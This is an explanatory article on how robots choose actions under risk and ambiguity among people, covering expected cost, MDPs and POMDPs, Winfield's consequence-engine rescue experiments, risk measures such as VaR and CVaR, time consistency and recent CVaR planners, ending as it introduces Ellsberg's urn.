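# How robots choose under risk and ambiguity among people

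## The decision a robot faces among people

A robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts physically without continuous human input. Examples include hospital delivery carts, warehouse vehicles, robot arms on a shared factory floor and driverless cars. Robots often have to act before they can determine from their sensors what the action will lead to. A wheel may slip, a parked van may hide a pedestrian, and the person ahead may turn either way. Research on how a machine should choose in these conditions is called decision-making under uncertainty, and it draws on economics, operations research, control theory, psychology and artificial intelligence.

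The basic principle for a robot's decision comes from economics. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions that reasonable preferences should meet. For instance, someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cookies should prefer apples to cookies. Anyone whose preferences meet the conditions can assign every outcome a number, called a utility, and should then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford engineer who studies aircraft collision avoidance, recounts this history in Stanford HAI's *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), an interview about his textbook. Robot engineers often work with cost, which is utility with the sign reversed, so worse outcomes get higher numbers. Minimising expected cost leads to the same choice as maximising expected utility.

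### Expected cost

A state is a description of the world at one moment, such as where the robot is, where the people are and how fast each is moving. An action is something the robot can do in that state, and an outcome is what may follow. Given an action *a*, each outcome *o* has a probability P(o | a) and a cost C(o). The expected cost of the action is the sum of the costs, each weighted by its probability:

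EC(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × C(o)

*One-Off Decisions*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's artificial-intelligence textbook, describes a delivery robot that has to reach the mail room. The robot falls down the stairs with probability 0.2 on the short way and 0.01 on the long way. It can wear pads, which soften a fall but add weight. On a scale from 0 to 100, taking the short way without pads has utility 100 if the robot doesn't fall and 3 if it does. With pads, these utilities are 95 and 35. The short way with pads therefore has an expected utility of 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83, compared with 80.6 for the short way without pads, 79.2 for the long way without pads and 74.55 for the long way with pads. The best plan is to wear the pads and take the short way, even though a fall is twenty times as likely there.

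In that case only the robot gets hurt. Here is an invented case, with invented numbers, in which somebody else might. A hospital delivery robot meets a patient with a walking frame in a corridor. It can wait until she has gone by, or it can pass her. Waiting costs 10. Passing costs 2 if she keeps her line and 100 if she steps across and the robot strikes her, and the robot's software estimates the probability of that collision at 0.05. The expected cost of passing is

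0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.9

This is less than 10, so a robot that minimises expected cost passes.

Whoever sets the corridor costs also sets how much risk of a collision the robot will accept. Poole and Mackworth define utility by comparing an outcome with a gamble. An outcome has utility 35 if the agent is indifferent between it and a lottery with a 35 per cent chance of the best result and a 65 per cent chance of the worst. By the same reasoning, the corridor costs make the robot indifferent between waiting for certain and passing with an 8.2 per cent chance of hitting the patient, because at that probability both actions cost 10. A hospital that would tolerate the gamble only at one chance in ten thousand would have to raise the cost of a collision from 100 to about 80,000. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory does not supply the right figure. Poole and Mackworth remark sourly that, although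 one may hope the utility function for aircraft maintenance minimises accidents, it often maximises the company's profit, and accidents are "simply costs taken into account".

*Sequential Decision Theory*, a chapter in Steven LaValle's planning textbook, explains minimizing expected cost as lowering the average cost over many executions of a plan, since nobody can predict the cost of a single one. Over a thousand such encounters, the hospital robot would have an average cost of 6.9 and hit about fifty patients, which most people would find unacceptable. Either the cost of 100 is far too low, or the average is the wrong measure, an objection that motivates measures of tail risk.

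### From one choice to a sequence

A robot makes many choices in a row, and each changes the situation in which it makes the next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *ESNI* (2022), a paper on domestic robots for elderly and disabled people, gives the standard definition in one line:

MDP = ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. R is the reward for taking an action in a state (a penalty is a negative reward), and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less than immediate ones. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, so the robot can ignore how it got there. The solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the best policy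 has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. A delivery robot that works its rounds day after day has what Poole and Mackworth call, in *Decision Processes*, an infinite-horizon problem. There is no final outcome to score, so the rewards have to come along the way.

An MDP assumes that the robot can see the state. In the corridor it cannot, because the thing that matters most is what the patient is about to do. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds this difficulty. Leaving out a limit on the number of steps, the definition that Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, use is

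POMDP = ⟨S, A, Ω, T, O, R, γ, b₀⟩

Here Ω is the set of possible observations, and O gives the probability of each observation in each state. The last item, b₀, is the robot's starting belief, a probability for each possible state of the world. After each action and observation, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of states that made the observation likely and lowers that of the others. The policy assigns actions to beliefs because the robot cannot observe the state directly.

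One consequence is that the robot can weigh the value of information against the delay in getting it. Lauri and colleagues describe a driverless car at a junction without signals. Accelerating would gain time immediately, but slowing down lets the car find out what the pedestrians and other drivers intend, which may get it across sooner. In a variation on the corridor case, suppose the robot can wait for a second, at a cost of 1, and watch the walking frame. The frame turns beforehand for 80 per cent of patients who would step across and 10 per cent of those who would keep their line. If it turns, which happens in 13.5 per cent of encounters, the probability of a collision on passing rises from 0.05 to about 0.30 and the robot should wait. If it does not turn, the probability falls to about 0.012 and the robot should pass. The expected cost of looking first is 5.06, against 6.9 for passing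 straight away, and collisions fall from 50 to 10 per thousand encounters.

According to Lauri and colleagues, POMDP planning is computationally intractable in the worst case, and exact methods that prepare a policy in advance suit problems of up to a few dozen states. A corridor with several people, each with a position, a speed and an intention, has far more states. Robots therefore rely on approximations, many of which sample possible futures and plan only from the current belief.

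### Risk and ambiguity

An MDP represents uncertainty about the effects of the robot's actions, and a POMDP adds uncertainty about the current state. In the Stanford HAI interview, Kochenderfer identifies two more sources of uncertainty, which are how others will respond and whether the designer's model of the world is right. Uncertainty about the model calls for a distinction between risk and ambiguity.

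Risk is uncertainty about outcomes when the robot or its designers know the probabilities or can estimate them well. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Many engineers similarly distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the world and which more data cannot reduce, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. Ambiguity is epistemic uncertainty about a probability.

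In the corridor example, the difference lies in how much evidence supports the figure 0.05. If the hospital has logged a thousand similar encounters and the patient stepped across in fifty of them, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.065. The robot should pass at any probability below 0.082, so the remaining uncertainty does not affect the choice. If the log holds only twenty encounters with one such step, the estimate is still 0.05 and the expected cost of passing is still 6.9, but the interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.25. The expected cost of passing is about 2 at the bottom of that range and more than 26 at the top. A robot that uses only the single estimate acts identically in both hospitals. People often treat such cases differently, a pattern made famous by Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem.

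A planner can also do without probabilities. LaValle distinguishes probabilistic planning from "nondeterministic" planning, in which the planner lists what might happen and looks for a plan that works in every case. In the corridor, a robot that plans this way always waits, because the worst result of passing is 100 and the worst result of waiting is 10. It would wait even if the patient stepped across only once in a million encounters, and on a busy ward it would deliver very little.

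### What people add

So far we have treated the patient as an uncertain part of the environment, much like a door that may swing open. In social interaction, people also differ from one another, respond to the robot, and judge it by norms.

Differences between people matter even when the average is right. Suppose one patient in ten is confused and steps across with probability 0.41, while the others do so with probability 0.01. The average is still 0.05, but passing has an expected loss of about 42 for a confused patient and about 3 for anyone else. A robot that uses only the average passes everyone and hits fifty patients in a thousand encounters. One that can tell the patients apart waits for those who are confused, passes the rest, and hits nine. Assigning every collision a loss of 100 also averages over differences between people, since the same knock may bruise a nurse and break a frail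 patient's hip.

People also react to what the robot does. The patient may stop when the robot starts to move, hurry, or step to the side the robot has just picked. The probability of a collision therefore depends on how the robot passes and on what she expects it to do. Her expectations change with experience. If the robots on a ward always give way, patients may learn to cross without looking, and last month's log will no longer reflect how they behave. An MDP can include a person's reactions if they follow a fixed pattern, but it does not naturally represent someone who is predicting the robot while the robot predicts her.

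Norms, the written and unwritten expectations about what one should or may do, also matter. The patient and the staff may believe that a machine should give way to a person with a walking frame, whatever the odds of harm. By that norm, a robot that passes her does wrong even on the nineteen occasions in twenty when nobody gets hurt. The list of outcomes in the corridor example leaves this wrong out. A designer could add it with a penalty, but would have to decide how large the penalty should be, and whether an obligation should be treated as a penalty at all.

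### Two people in danger

When a second person is present, a robot must also decide whose safety comes first. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an early experiment on this question with a physical robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The small wheeled robot ran a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which the paper calls a consequence engine. A tracking system supplied the positions of everything that moved. For each action the robot could take, the engine simulated what would happen to the robot and to the others nearby. An evaluator then scored the danger to each: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into a hole. In the paper's example, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four options.

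| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right (bumps into the person) | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If every action left the person equally safe, the robot took an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it took the action that was safest for the person. Here that means turning right and bumping into her, which an ordinary collision-avoidance rule would forbid. Winfield and colleagues compared the result with Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They did not claim that the robot was ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept.

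Every half second, the engine simulated about thirty possible moves, ten seconds ahead, assuming that everyone else would continue in a straight line at the same speed. The simulator ran on a laptop because it needed more computing power than the robot carried. To score that many moves, Winfield and colleagues replaced the hand-made table with a sum of two pulls, one towards the robot's goal and a stronger one towards anyone in danger. The scheme compares the scores of one simulated future for each move, without probabilities, so it is not an expected-cost rule. It handles uncertainty by rerunning the simulations at short intervals.

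The trials used a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, in a small arena. Other robots acted as "proxy humans". They could not sense the hole but automatically steered away from obstacles, so the robot being tested could save one by getting in its way. When alone, this robot always avoided the hole. When one proxy human was heading for the hole, the robot left its path, diverted the proxy and then continued to its goal, succeeding in every run.

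Then the experimenters added a second proxy human, as far from the hole as the first. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports the results of 33 runs. The robot rescued one proxy human in 16 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 it rescued neither, although it had time to reach one. The videos showed the robot starting towards one, detecting the other's danger, turning towards that one, and losing the time it needed to reach either. The paper attributes the successful rescues to noise. Small differences in starting position and timing meant that the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and the robot was already on its way before the engine detected the other.

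Two gaps produced the 14 failures. First, the rule ranked people above the robot but could not rank one person above another. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left that ranking out because they held that it needs an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. The second gap, which has little to do with ethics, was that the engine kept no memory of its last choice, so it could make a sensible decision every half second and still save nobody. The robot would have rescued somebody if it had stuck to any preference, even one chosen by coin toss.

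Formal proof did not remove the weakness. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine as a program that a model checker could examine across all its possible executions. They proved that the engine never selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole unless it predicted the same for every alternative. They also tested the program in a simulated five-by-five grid with two humans, who each had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The first human never fell in, but the second fell in with probability 0.71875. The robot's opening move, made before either human was in danger, always took it to the far corner, which left the hole between it and the second human. The engine followed its rule, but Dennis and colleagues point out that it simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot predict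 that a harmless move will leave only bad ones. The grid was much cruder than the arena, so the 72 per cent figure is weak evidence about physical robots.

Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports a later repeat of the two-person dilemma with humanoid robots, in which the rescuer changed course in three of five trials. In some experiments the robot could call out "danger!" If the proxy human replied that it had understood, the robot reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on. Winfield also describes two robots with identical consequence engines approaching each other head-on. They passed smoothly in four of five runs. In the fifth, each predicted that the other would keep straight on, so both turned into each other's path and sidestepped back and forth, as pedestrians sometimes do, before getting past. All these "people" were machines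 with simple, fixed programs, so the trials test the decision procedure, not how a patient would react to a robot that suddenly cut across her path.

Researchers have continued to build on the design. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a version that ranks simulated tasks explicitly by Asimov's three laws, checked against every possible combination of predicted results. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) argues that purely rule-based simulation may adapt poorly to changing and uncertain surroundings. For robots that handle objects, it proposes combining a learned estimate of ethical risk with symbolic checks. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises consequence engines for judging individual actions or short plans, which is closer to what went wrong in the 14 failed runs. It proposes instead keeping a running total of how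 far the machine's behaviour has strayed from what is acceptable over a whole course of action.

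## Choosing when the probabilities are known

If the hospital finds fifty collisions in a thousand encounters unacceptable, it can keep the robot's costs and change how the planner combines them with the probabilities. A risk measure is a rule that turns the distribution of an action's costs into one number that the planner uses to rank actions. Expected cost is one such measure. To compare it with others, suppose the robot's figures are correct, so waiting costs 10, and passing costs 2 with probability 0.95 and 100 with probability 0.05.

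Instead of averaging an action's possible costs, a planner can score the action by its worst possible cost. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, find neither extreme satisfactory as a general rule. A passenger would not be reassured that her driverless car does not crash on average, but a car whose only goal was never to crash would never drive. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, make the same point about a rescue robot in rubble. The robot may find no route at all if it plans for the worst case, while planning for the average may lead it to take a route that ends the mission.

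### Scoring the corridor

An older compromise, which Akella and colleagues trace to Harry Markowitz's model of financial portfolios, adds a penalty for spread:

MV(a) = E[C] + β × Var[C]

Here E[C] is the expected cost, Var[C] is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and β sets the size of the penalty. Waiting always costs 10, so it has no variance and scores 10 whatever β is. Passing has a variance of about 456. With β at 0.005, passing scores 9.2 and the robot passes. With β at 0.01, passing scores 11.5 and the robot waits. The choice also depends on the units. If the hospital wrote every cost in units a tenth of the size, waiting would score 100, but the variance of passing would grow a hundredfold. With β still at 0.005, passing would score 297 and the robot would wait.

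A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad event, such as a collision:

P(collision | a) ≤ α

With the limit at 5 per cent, the robot may pass, because the probability is exactly 0.05. The corresponding risk measure is value at risk, or VaR, which is the lowest cost that the action exceeds with probability no greater than α:

VaR_α(C) = min { z : P(C > z) ≤ α }

At 5 per cent, the VaR of passing is 2. It would still be 2 if being struck had a cost of 10,000 instead of 100, although the expected cost of passing would then be about 502. A planner that leaves safety to the constraint and minimises only delay would pass in both cases. Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints for events that either happen or don't, and with such a constraint the hospital does not have to assign a cost to a collision. But a bruise and a broken hip both count as one collision. The constraint also allows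 passing at a collision probability of 0.05 and forbids it at 0.051. Even the log of a thousand encounters only places the probability between about 0.04 and 0.065, which is too wide a range to show whether the robot is within the limit.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. Two formulas give the same number:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_t(C) dt

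CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(0, C − z)] / α }

The worst 10 per cent of encounters are the 5 per cent in which the robot hits the patient and another 5 per cent in which nothing happens. Their average cost is (100 + 2) / 2 = 51, so the robot waits. If hitting the patient had a cost of 10,000, the average would rise to 5,001. With α at 1, CVaR equals the expected cost, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case. Some papers state the level as the fraction left out, so their 0.9 is the 0.1 used here. CVaR is never lower than VaR at the same level, so a limit on CVaR also enforces the matching chance constraint.

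| Rule | Passing | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 6.9 | 10 | Pass |
| Worst case | 100 | 10 | Wait |
| Mean plus variance, β = 0.01 | 11.5 | 10 | Wait |
| VaR, worst 5% | 2 | 10 | Pass |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 51 | 10 | Wait |

Akella and colleagues also describe a stricter measure, entropic value at risk, which is the minimum over z > 0 of (1/z) × ln(E[e^(zC)] / α). It is never lower than CVaR at the same level. For passing, it is about 89 at the 10 per cent level.

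How much CVaR adds depends on how varied the outcomes are. When passing has only two outcomes and the probability of a collision, *p*, is no greater than α, its CVaR is 2 + 98*p*/α. Using the worst 10 per cent therefore has the same effect as multiplying the probability of a collision by ten. The robot passes only if *p* is below about 0.8 per cent, compared with 8.2 per cent for expected cost. Using expected cost but raising the cost of a collision from 100 to 982 would give the same choices. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs in this way soon becomes "cost function hacking", and with many degrees of harm it is hard to foresee what an adjustment will do. But someone using CVaR must still judge how much risk is tolerable. With a collision still costing 100, a hospital that would accept a one in ten thousand chance of a collision would have to set α at about 0.12 per cent.

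The level also affects whether the robot treats some patients differently from others. Suppose it can tell confused patients, who step across with probability 0.41, from the others, who do so with probability 0.01. At the 10 per cent level, the CVaR of passing one of the others is 11.8, so the robot waits for everybody. At 20 per cent, that CVaR falls to 6.9, and the robot waits only for the confused patients.

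### Six axioms for a robot's risk measure

Banks faced the choice between VaR and CVaR before roboticists did. Majumdar and Pavone recount that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its market risk guidelines from VaR to CVaR in 2014. By then, finance theorists had worked out conditions that a sensible risk measure should meet, and Majumdar and Pavone adapted these conditions for robotics.

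They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit money before the robot may operate. The deposit must satisfy the agency that the owner can cover any costs that arise. The risk of operating a robot with uncertain costs Z is the required deposit, ρ(Z). The rule for setting deposits should have six properties.

| Axiom | Condition | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A car that costs less than another in both sun and rain needs no larger a deposit |
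| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A certain extra charge raises the deposit by exactly that charge |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(bZ) = bρ(Z) for b ≥ 0 | Multiplying every cost by ten multiplies the deposit by ten, as a change of currency would |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may make up for the other's failure |
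| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ rise and fall together | Two robots that always do badly at the same time earn no discount |
| Law invariance | If Z and Z′ have the same distribution, then ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) | Two tasks with the same chances of the same costs need the same deposit |

Expected cost, worst case and CVaR have all six properties. Mean plus variance has only law invariance, and Majumdar and Pavone give a small example in which it ranks the worse of two controllers higher. The controllers face four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4, so the first is never worse and is sometimes better. The first has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25, so with β at 1 it scores 3.75. The second has a higher mean, 2.75, but a variance of only 0.6875, so it scores 3.4375. A robot that minimized this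 measure would choose the second controller, because the first controller's occasional low cost raises its variance.

VaR fails only subadditivity, but it can lead to a more alarming choice. Suppose one action costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At a level of 0.3, the VaR is 2 for the first action and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimizes VaR chooses the second and risks a cost of ten billion to save 0.01. At the same level, the CVaR is about 2.7 for the first action and about 6.7 billion for the second.

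The lack of this property also causes trouble for a hospital with more than one robot, because each robot can meet a limit that the fleet as a whole exceeds. Suppose two robots pass two patients, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of a collision. Each robot satisfies a 5 per cent limit and has a VaR of 2, but the chance that at least one of them hits somebody is 7.8 per cent, and the VaR of the pair is 102.

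Majumdar and Pavone also cite a theorem from finance showing that every measure with all six properties is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. A planner could, for instance, give equal weight to the expected cost and the worst-10-per-cent CVaR, which would give passing a score of about 29. The theorem does not specify the weights, but Majumdar and Pavone suggest that a robot might learn them from how people judge risk in the same kind of task.

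### Money, hedging and the person who is hurt

The axioms rest on Majumdar and Pavone's initial premise that all costs are in money. Without it, the deposit has no clear meaning. The premise is harmless for fuel, repairs and wear. A hospital can also put a sum on a broken hip, as courts and insurers do. But that sum is what the hospital would owe afterwards, and owing it does not permit the hospital to break a hip whenever the benefit is larger.

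The premise also affects whether a robot needs a risk measure at all. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities from comparisons between gambles, so these utilities already include any dislike of risk. If the corridor costs came from such comparisons, a planner that applied CVaR to them would count that dislike twice. Repair bills do not come from such comparisons, so a planner that uses them has to account for the attitude to risk separately. Even then, an agent that ranks gambles by CVaR violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Whether a robot may be risk-averse on other people's behalf is also a moral question.

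Majumdar and Pavone think that monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and law invariance should arguably apply to any robot. Two of these four are harder to justify than they suggest when the robot is among people. One is positive homogeneity, which they defend as a change of units, but the formula also applies when the harm itself increases tenfold. An owner who could pay for one injury might go bankrupt after ten, so a regulator could reasonably ask for more than ten times the deposit.

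A law-invariant risk measure depends only on the distribution of losses, not on who is hurt. Suppose one delivery route always exposes the same frail patient to a small risk, while another spreads the same total risk over everyone on the ward. If the two routes have the same distribution of losses, the measure rates them equally. This is right for repair bills, but many people would see the first route as unfair to the patient.

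They themselves have doubts about subadditivity and comonotone additivity, the two axioms on spreading risk. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but it cannot do one task without the other, so it is unclear what their separate risks would mean. Hedging is just as doubtful where people get hurt, since one robot's punctual delivery does not make up for another robot breaking someone's hip. Subadditivity can still be justified without the hedging argument. In the fleet example, it stops the hospital from certifying robots one by one and missing the danger they pose together.

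### Risk over several steps

A robot that makes a series of choices reassesses its plan as it learns more, and a risk measure that works for a single choice can then give contradictory results. The hospital robot in the previous section could watch the walking frame before deciding. Suppose it plans to wait if the frame turns, which happens in 13.5 per cent of encounters, and to pass otherwise. Suppose also that the penalty for looking is small enough to ignore, and that the hospital accepts a plan if its CVaR over the worst 20 per cent of outcomes is no more than 10.

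Before the robot looks, the plan leads to a collision in 1 per cent of encounters, a wait in 13.5 per cent and an uneventful pass in the rest. The worst 20 per cent of encounters have an average cost of 12.3, so the plan is unacceptable. After the robot looks, it waits if the frame turned, at a cost of 10. If the frame did not turn, the robot passes, with a CVaR of about 7.7. Both values are acceptable. The hospital would therefore reject the plan before the robot looks but approve it afterwards, whatever the robot saw.

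The two assessments use different tails. Before the look, the worst 20 per cent of encounters include every collision and every wait. Afterwards, each state has its own worst 20 per cent. In the state where the frame did not turn, uneventful passes outnumber the collisions in that tail and dilute them.

The opposite contradiction can also occur. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control*, describe a two-step process in which each step goes up or down. The final cost is 0 if both steps go the same way and 100 if they differ. The probability of going up is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the risk measure uses whichever gives the higher expected cost. Before the first step, both probabilities give an expected cost of 48, so the gamble looks better than a certain cost of 50. After the first step, whichever way it went, the higher expected cost is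 60, so the gamble looks worse.

A limit on variance can make a planner seek losses. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which the first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the second stage always costs 10, the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. A planner that must keep the variance below 25 rejects that plan. It chooses one in which the second stage costs 20 after a lucky start and 10 after an unlucky one, giving up the benefit of the lucky start so that the total is always 20.

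Time consistency rules such reversals out. If one plan is at least as good as another in every state the robot may reach next, and their costs up to then are the same, it must also be at least as good now. Planners can achieve this by nesting one-step risk measures:

ρ = Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + … + ρ_{N−1}(Z_N)))

Z₀ to Z_N are the costs at each step, and each ρ measures the risk of the next step from the robot's state at that time. The planner works backwards from the end. In the corridor, the later risks are 10 with probability 0.135 and about 7.7 with probability 0.865. The worst-20-per-cent CVaR of those two numbers is about 9.2, so the plan is acceptable from the start. In the up-and-down example, the later risk is always 60, so the nested risk is also 60 and the robot prefers the certain cost of 50 at both times. Chow and Pavone cite a theorem that every time-consistent measure has this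 nested form under weak assumptions.

Nesting makes the result harder to interpret, as Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge. A hospital manager can understand "the average cost of the worst tenth of trips", but a nested CVaR is not the average of any fixed fraction of trips. It can also be far more cautious than its level suggests. Suppose a collision costing 100 requires a missed detection and then a slipping brake, each with a 10 per cent chance, and there are no other costs. The collision happens once in a hundred trips, so the ordinary worst-10-per-cent CVaR is 10. With nesting, the risk after a missed detection is 100, because a slipping brake makes up the entire worst 10 per cent of outcomes at that step. The missed detection makes up the worst 10 per cent at the step before, so the nested risk at the start is also 100, the same as the worst case.

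*Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) describes an alternative: compute the best plan from the starting point and forbid later revision. This keeps the ordinary CVaR and its plain meaning, but the calculation is harder. Miller and Yang (2015) explain in *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* that time inconsistency prevents the direct use of dynamic programming, the standard method of solving a problem backwards from its last step. They split the problem into an outer and an inner one. This can work because fixing *z* in the second formula for CVaR leaves only an expected cost to minimise. A fixed plan suits a robot among people less well. Many robots replan continually, and a robot has good reason to replan when someone behaves in a way its model left out.

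A planner that limits a time-consistent risk measure while minimising something else may still produce a plan that breaks the limit when it checks again later. Chow and Pavone address this by making the remaining risk allowance part of the state. At each step, the planner chooses an action and a new allowance for every state that might follow. The cost of the present step plus the one-step risk of the new allowances must not exceed the old allowance. They note that many robotics planners with probability limits assess risk only from the start.

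### CVaR in two planners from 2026

Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, use CVaR for robots that commit themselves too early. A robot may enter a narrow passage that is clear when it sets off and then find that a moving obstacle has closed it. RCSP stands for Risk-Sensitive Conjectural Scenario Planning. The planner keeps a short list of simple guesses about how nearby obstacles move, such as standing still, keeping a constant speed, yielding or moving aggressively. It gives more weight to guesses that fit recent observations and samples possible futures from the weighted list. It then scores every available velocity command *u* in those futures:

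J(u) = average progress − λ × CVaR_α(risk)

The risk in each future comes from the moment when the robot's clearance is worst, and λ sets how much progress the robot will give up for safety. Han and Zhu chose CVaR because an average can hide a few dangerous futures, while a worst-case score can make the robot brake or take a long detour because of a single outlier. Before the robot moves, a separate safety filter checks that the chosen command leaves enough clearance over a short distance, and may replace it.

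They tested the planner in two simulated bottlenecks, with 30 runs in each. They compared it with a local planner in the style of the dynamic window approach (DWA), a standard method that selects among the velocities the robot can reach at that moment.

| Planner | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| RCSP | 100% | 0% |
| RCSP without updating its guesses | 100% | 0% |
| Average risk instead of CVaR, with filter | 98.3% | 1.7% |
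| CVaR without filter | 18.3% | 46.7% |
| DWA-style | 0% | 100% |

Replacing CVaR with the average changed the result of one run in sixty, whereas the planner performed very badly without the filter. The filter also did well without CVaR. When Han and Zhu added it to a widely used navigation system in another simulator, the success rate rose from 53 to 97 per cent. These tests therefore support sampling possible futures and checking commands more strongly than they support using CVaR.

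RCSP did less well on a public benchmark that Han and Zhu had not designed. By the benchmark's official measure, DWA succeeded in 97 per cent of runs and RCSP in 80 per cent, although RCSP more often finished within 45 centimetres of the goal. RCSP is also slow. In the bottlenecks it took about 0.54 seconds to choose a command, during which a person walking normally covers about 70 centimetres. The DWA-style planner took 0.02 seconds. Han and Zhu did not test RCSP on a physical robot.

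CVaR itself adds to the computation because it uses only the sampled futures in the tail. Han and Zhu prove a limit on the sampling error under which halving the tail fraction requires four times as many futures. With twenty commands, risks between 0 and 1 and 95 per cent confidence, guaranteeing the worst-10-per-cent CVaR to within 0.1 would take about 33,000 futures, while guaranteeing the average to the same precision would take about 330. In practice, fewer are often enough. The guarantee covers only the planner's model of the obstacles, which may be wrong.

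RCSP uses a fixed tail fraction. A level cautious enough for a crowd may be needlessly slow in an empty hall, so Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, trained a neural network to set the level as the robot moves. The network proposes a motion and gives each nearby obstacle its own risk level and an extra safety margin. An optimiser then finds the closest motion to the proposal that satisfies a CVaR limit on how fast the robot may use up its clearance. For each way an obstacle might move (straight on, or swerving left or right), the limit is

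μ − k(β)σ ≥ 0

Here μ is the expected safety score, σ is its standard deviation and β is the risk level. The multiplier *k* is about 1.75 at a risk level of 10 per cent and 0.80 at 50 per cent, so a lower level requires a larger safety margin. The network was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and the optimiser was part of the training.

In 500 simulated episodes with twenty moving obstacles, the robot reached its goal 97.0 per cent of the time and collided 2.6 per cent of the time. The best competing method, which also trained a network together with a safety optimiser but ignored the uncertainty in the obstacles' motion, succeeded in 83.2 per cent of episodes. A CVaR controller with a fixed level and no learning succeeded in 54.6 per cent, slightly less than a similar controller without CVaR. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of obstacles to thirty,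 more than in training, their robot still succeeded in 88.2 per cent of episodes, against 48.2 per cent for a learned policy with a safety filter added afterwards. But their robot took 16 seconds on average to reach the goal, compared with 6 for the filtered policy.

Learning which obstacles to keep more distance from helped more than adapting the risk level. Success fell from 97.0 to 92.0 per cent when the margins were learned but the risk levels were fixed, and to 85.4 per cent when the risk levels were learned but the margin was fixed.

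The simulator gave the robot the true probabilities of the obstacles' swerves, which would not be available on a real ward or street. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the test results. Wang and colleagues prove that if the risk levels at each step add up to no more than β, the chance of staying safe for K steps is at least (1 − β)^K. They set β at 0.5 and the robot acts ten times a second, so after one second the guaranteed chance of staying safe is about 0.1 per cent. A tighter version of the same proof gives roughly 10 per cent. To guarantee 95 per cent safety over seven seconds by the simpler formula, β would have to be about 0.0007. When no motion satisfies the limits, the software relaxes them so that the robot can still act, and the guarantee no longer applies.

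## Choosing when the probabilities are not known

A hospital that has just bought its robot may have no log of the robot's encounters with people. Suppose records from other wards show only that the probability of a collision on passing is between 0.02 and 0.10. The expected cost of passing is then 3.96 at the bottom of the range and 11.8 at the top, while the cost of waiting is still 10. The two are equal at a probability of about 0.082, so the robot should pass if the true probability is lower than that and wait if it is higher.

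### Ellsberg's urn

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to cases like this. He set out axioms under which a person acts as if she had a probability for every event, even where nobody has measured a frequency. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that violate these axioms. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random.

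| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

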